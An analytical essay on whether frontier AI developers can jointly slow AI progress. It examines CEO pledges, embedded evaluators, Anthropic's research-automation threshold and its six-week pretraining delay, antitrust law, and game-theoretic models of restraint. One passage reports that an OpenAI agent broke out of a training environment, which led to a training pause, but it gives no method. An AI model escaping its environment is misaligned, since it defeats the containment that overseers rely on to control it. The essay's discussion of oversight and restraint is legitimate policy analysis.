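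*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work.

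This was a very effective way to create common knowledge that the leaders were worried, but they named no speed, limit or date, so none of them could later be caught breaking their word. They also had another motive, because members of Congress were demanding action before the November elections. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

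Altman did announce one decision that could cost money. He said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But a company can have many reasons to postpone a share sale, and the delay did not limit OpenAI's research.

### Who let the evaluators in?

Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan, whatever its rivals did. These evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. They would have desks, badges and company laptops, and would check whether the company was following its own safety practices. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He added that companies didn't need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. Musk and Hassabis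 made no such commitment in their posts on 12 September.

Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, which makes this the clearest case of a company starting to keep a definite promise within three months of making it. OpenAI matched the promise, but rivals learn nothing from a promise to admit evaluators until the evaluators are at work and free to report what they find.

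Amodei also wrote that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps across the industry. Government backing makes embedded evaluators a more visible standard, so a company that refuses them will attract more attention. But if the accord only recommends them, a company can still refuse without breaking any rule.

A review published in November shows the value and limits of such access. METR examined Anthropic's August risk report using a private version of it and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, but METR could disclose any removals and whether the missing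 material was important to the findings. A rival therefore gets an independent judgement but can't check all the evidence behind it.

### OpenAI's pause and the Paris Call

OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after one of its AI agents broke out of a training environment. The company later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It cites the episode as a reason for shared rules, so that cautious companies aren't left behind. This suggests that its rivals did not pause too.

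The pause is evidence that a leading developer will interrupt its most valuable work after an accident. It is weaker evidence about norms, because a company whose agent has just escaped has its own reasons to stop and repair the environment. Under the coordinated pausing plan that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, the other developers would have paused similar work too. Amodei had urged every company to act as if the July break-out had happened to it, but left each to decide what to do.

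Six countries and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The alerts could help with the gap that Mengesha describes. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, so signatories can keep their promises without slowing development.

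### The threshold that Anthropic reached in November

On 10 November, less than nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic disclosed that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic reaches this threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress (two years' progress in one) that is probably due to automation. It based its decision on what it expected from future models, and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold.

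The disclosure appeared in an amendment to the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Anthropic also admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A developer's rivals will find such a change even harder to see than the developer does.

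The exact position of the threshold was also in dispute. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from the private version that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. It thought the company might have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Anthropic had revised its definition of the threshold in April and again in July, and wrote that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

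Anthropic's 2025 policy required safeguards at a similar threshold and committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate ones. Anthropic might therefore have had to stop under that policy, although the definitions differ too much to be certain. Under the current policy, it plans to log and analyse all its critical AI development work, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment more systematically, and report on the results. It also recommends stricter measures for the industry, but says it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

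The commitments about competitors also did not clearly require a delay. Amodei believes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that nobody else would soon build a comparable model.

### Six weeks, or three days?

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better security for the model and better alignment before training it, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to safety-related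 projects.

This went further than the company's earlier statements suggested. After reading the original prospectus in October, Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) concluded that Anthropic would admit evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. He also read it as saying that the business would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to improve AI. Anthropic therefore held back despite a strong commercial reason not to.

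How much it gave up is less clear. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is almost half the lead. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives an estimate, based on the AI Futures Project's model, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

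The estimate is so low because Anthropic postponed one training run and did not stop its research. The two figures measure different things, and a delay could lose a company customers while doing little to slow the field. Anthropic may also recover some of the lost progress if its researchers can use the time to improve the next run. Its rivals can't tell how large the sacrifice was, so they have little reason to change what they expect of Anthropic. The transfer of 100 employees may be a better sign, especially if evaluators can confirm that it lasts.

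Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what such waits would achieve if companies kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

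| What the wait would postpone | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days |

The effect is modest because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is usually only slightly worse. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two, but even the longer wait of 60 to 90 days falls well short of that. Anthropic would accept that wait under a common rule. On its own, it has adopted a 14-day wait, and only as an experiment. Gan's model would predict this difference for a company that can't count on its rivals to wait too.

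Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day. They called on developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control to build it, and that every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment. But as Constantin notes, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI could therefore endorse the proposal on 30 November without changing its plans for December.

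Anthropic's delay will be only partly easier to judge. Amodei named a month for starting the run and said the company first wanted a higher standard of security and alignment, but his announcement didn't specify the standard. If pretraining begins in January, rivals may know that the delay has ended but not whether Anthropic met its standard or only started because the date arrived.

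## What are the strongest objections to developers holding back together?

Even if the leading American developers all kept to a limit, the result could be harmful. They might lose their lead to someone less careful, break competition law, shield themselves from new rivals, or delay medical and economic gains. Some critics also think only law can make companies hold back.

### Would outsiders take the lead?

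An American norm could leave out Chinese companies, newcomers, and open-weight projects, which publish their models' parameters for anyone to download and run. In June 2026, Anthropic's research institute warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. The institute wanted any pause to include well-resourced labs in several countries.

How much time could a group gain without the outsiders? Suppose an outsider is six months behind and keeps working at the old pace, while the group slows to half speed. The outsider draws level after 12 months. By then, the group has made six months' worth of progress, so the slowdown has delayed the frontier by six months. If the group slowed only to nine-tenths of its old speed, the outsider would need five years to catch up, but the delay would again be six months. In general, a group that is *m* months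 ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of its old speed keeps its lead for

*m*/(1 − *s*) months,

and multiplying this by 1 − *s* gives a total delay of *m*. The group can therefore gain as much time as its lead, and no more. In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, which would require a lead of that length or some cooperation from outsiders.

The calculation may be too pessimistic, because outsiders learn from the leaders and would probably slow down somewhat if the leaders did. The group can also avoid falling behind by speeding up again once an outsider reaches the limit, if it notices in time. But it will have lost its lead, which matters a great deal to anyone who thinks the lead protects the United States.

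A disaster would hurt outsiders too, but they may have less to lose. In an earlier example, racing alone was worth 14 if nothing went wrong and joint restraint was worth 10, so a developer would hold back if it thought racing alone carried more than a 29 percent risk of disaster. If a limit left an outsider so far behind that joint restraint was worth only 6 to it, it would hold back only if it thought the risk was above 57 percent. Outsiders are therefore more likely to accept a limit that lets them catch up than one that keeps everyone in their current position.

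Open-weight projects pose a further problem because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas a company can withdraw a model from its customers. A limit would have to prevent the release of the weights, since developers couldn't undo it by returning to restraint afterwards.

ABC News describes three kinds of agreement that Amodei thinks the United States could seek with its adversaries. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and the hardest would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent.

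One weakness of the comparison with nuclear arms control is that satellites could count missile silos but can't show how quickly a laboratory's models are improving. The easiest agreement also wouldn't slow anyone down. It would give the two governments a reason to talk, but if both kept it, each would learn little about whether the other would accept a limit that did slow its development. Neither government signed the Paris Call in November, and the Trump administration has said it wants American companies to outpace their Chinese competitors.

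### When does slowing down together break the law?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on collusion, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains how it could apply to AI in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, published by Lawfare in June. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, meaning illegal regardless of any justification. Agreements to restrict output are usually among these, and a joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

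Companies violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act only if they have an agreement. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that watching one another and acting alike is not enough by itself. A court can still infer an agreement from circumstances such as private meetings, or from conduct that would make no sense for a company unless it knew its rivals would do the same.

Developers are in a stronger legal position if they reach a focal point without talks than if they make a pledge. If several developers separately decided to stay below 10^26 operations because laws had already made that number familiar, each could say that it had promised its rivals nothing. In a stag hunt, each could also say that restraint was in its own interest, given what it expected the others to do. A contract that takes effect when enough companies sign is plainly an agreement, and a public offer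 to slow down if rivals do could become evidence of one if they accept.

Felstead applies the same distinction to the coordinated pausing plan by Alaga and Schuett. Voluntary pauses raise little concern because each company decides for itself. A formal pact could be illegal per se. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help to prove that an agreement exists.

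Courts may not accept safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because a catastrophe would harm people who had no part in any transaction. Even so, a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages equal to three times the harm.

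A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 may test some of these arguments. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four chatbot subscribers sued the companies on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. The subscribers say the companies agreed to slow down, mainly through Amodei's essay of 12 September and the other leaders' replies that day, and that this makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the employees' statement from July. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for regulation.

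The leaders named no speed, limit or date, which makes the plaintiffs' case harder. A definite limit with a start date would be more useful both to the companies and to anyone suing them.

### Do developers need a waiver?

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI could begin work without one. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had already tried to legislate an antitrust exemption. But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed a way to hold safety talks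 without an exemption.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. Several instead wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a specific plan. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another argued that the engineers' case may prevent agencies from weighing safety against lost competition, which would limit what guidance could permit.

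Federal antitrust guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits or bind state attorneys general, but it could still make shared tests and incident alerts less risky. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing avenues give companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A firm limit on progress is a harder antitrust problem. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, since companies obeying it would not be conspiring.

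### Whose interests would a limit protect?

A limit meant to protect the public can also help companies avoid competition. Suppose competition would bring credit card interest rates down to 15 percent, and the law caps them at 18. That cap is too high to lower rates, but it gives banks an obvious rate to settle on. A bank that expects its rivals to charge 18 percent can charge that much too without losing many customers.

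Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, found that tacit collusion at price ceilings was common among US credit card issuers in the early 1980s. Most issuers faced a state ceiling on interest rates, and well over half charged exactly the maximum. Some probably had no choice, because high borrowing costs would otherwise have pushed their rates above the ceiling. Knittel and Stango allowed for this in their statistical model and still found that a significant share of issuers matched ceilings that weren't holding their rates down.

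Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan (2020), in *Who Bears the Welfare Costs of Monopoly?*, summarize the numbers and add their own:

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Knittel and Stango's data, 1979 to 1989 | 18 percent was the relevant cap for about 80 percent of issuers |
| The same data, compared across states | The gap between card rates and banks' borrowing costs was wider where ceilings were tight than where there were none |
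| Quarterly reports from about 200 banks a year, 1975 to 1982 | In 54 percent of reports, a bank's lowest and highest rates were both 18 percent |
| The same banks in 1981 | Over 60 percent charged every customer 18 percent |

Banks that charged some customers less than 18 percent could have cut their rates further, but they barely did when interest rates fell unexpectedly. Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan acknowledge that long-term commitments to customers, instead of weak competition, could partly explain this.

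The study supports both sides of the argument about AI. It suggests that many rivals can coordinate around a conspicuous number for years without an explicit agreement. But the banks made money by matching the ceiling, whereas AI developers would have to forgo some by holding back. In an earlier version of the paper, Knittel and Stango found tacit collusion more likely in concentrated markets, and frontier AI is far more concentrated than credit cards were. They also found that more firms entered markets with collusion. By the end of the 1980s, competition across state lines had made the arrangement harder to sustain, so outsiders can threaten a focal point whether it serves profit or safety.

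Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, made a similar complaint about AI companies that request both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He said they want barriers to entry that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). This is a good objection to licences or tests that newcomers can't afford. It is weaker against a ceiling on capability, which restricts the leader first and lets others catch up. A ceiling would still reduce competition to build better models, so developers would need to keep competing on price and everything else below the ceiling.

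In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry set its own pace at all. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, since Anthropic still plans to sell shares to the public. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by the government and the threat of large fines. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk may eventually apply for a job at the company. Karpf instead compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

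Evaluators can support a norm without the power to punish, because rivals can respond to a breach themselves. If a company threw its evaluators out, that would also warn its rivals. But evaluators can only play this role if they report what they find, so someone other than the company should pay them, and they should be free to publish without its consent.

The case for joint restraint doesn't give a few executives the right to decide how fast a technology that affects everyone should develop. But they already make that decision when they race, so abandoning joint restraint wouldn't give it to the public. Amodei himself writes that society must have a say. Publishing the limit, the reasons for it and the conditions for lifting it would at least let people outside the companies challenge them.

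### What would people lose by waiting?

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If Amodei is right about the benefits, even a short delay could lead to many deaths.

A simple calculation shows how much safety a delay would have to provide. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI causes a disaster and the benefits never arrive. Suppose also that people value benefits 3 percent less if they come a year later. Waiting a year is worthwhile if the new probability of disaster, *d*, satisfies

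0.97 × (1 − *d*) > 0.80, that is, if *d* is below about 17.5 percent.

A year's delay would have to reduce the risk of disaster by at least 2.5 percentage points. If people valued a year's delay at 10 percent instead, it would have to reduce the risk by about 9 points. The calculation leaves out the people a disaster would kill, and counting them would strengthen the case for waiting. It also averages over everyone, though someone who will die this year without a new treatment may gain nothing from a safer future.

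A delay does only harm if developers don't use it well. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful AI. He says researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that pacing would not mean halting progress. Doctors and scientists could also keep using existing models during a slowdown. The postponements Anthropic has announced so far may delay dangerous capabilities by only days or weeks, so they probably do little harm to patients and little good for safety.

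### Does a norm prepare the way for law or replace it?

Critics who think only law will work can point to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed it but no lab paused. One expert consulted by the Chamber of Commerce likewise concluded from developers' behaviour that governments should regulate them in advance.

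The obvious reply is that laws take time. Amodei (2026) warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could be transformed in that time. President Trump rejected the industry's calls for regulation in September. An American law also would not bind a laboratory in China.

But law and norms can also work together. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets 11 if it races alone, 10 if both hold back, 4 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Suppose a law fines any developer that exceeds the limit. The table shows the average fine, which accounts for the chance of not getting caught.

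| Average fine | Racing alone | Both racing | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 4 | no amount is enough |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 33% |
| 5 | 6 | −1 | none |

With an average fine of 5, each developer holds back regardless of what it expects its rival to do. With a fine of 2 or 3, the law makes joint restraint an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee it, and a norm could lead developers to choose it. A weak law and a norm can therefore succeed together where neither would work alone. The law could also supply the conspicuous number and remove much of the antitrust risk.

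The history of recombinant DNA suggests that voluntary restraint can both lead to rules and hold back legislation. The 1974 pause led to official guidelines, which private companies followed partly to avoid a law.

AI companies could support or oppose regulation. A company that already accepts evaluators has a reason to want a law that makes its rivals accept them too, and Amodei has asked governments to do this. But it also has a reason to oppose rules stricter than the ones it chose for itself. Lawmakers may feel less need to act if they believe the voluntary arrangement is working, even if no company has faced a large commercial temptation to break it.

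Developers could keep up the pressure for a law by promising restraint only until a fixed date. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, a known end date gives each developer a reason to cheat before it arrives. Promising restraint until a law passes would avoid a fixed end date, but would let developers prolong their own arrangement by lobbying against the law.
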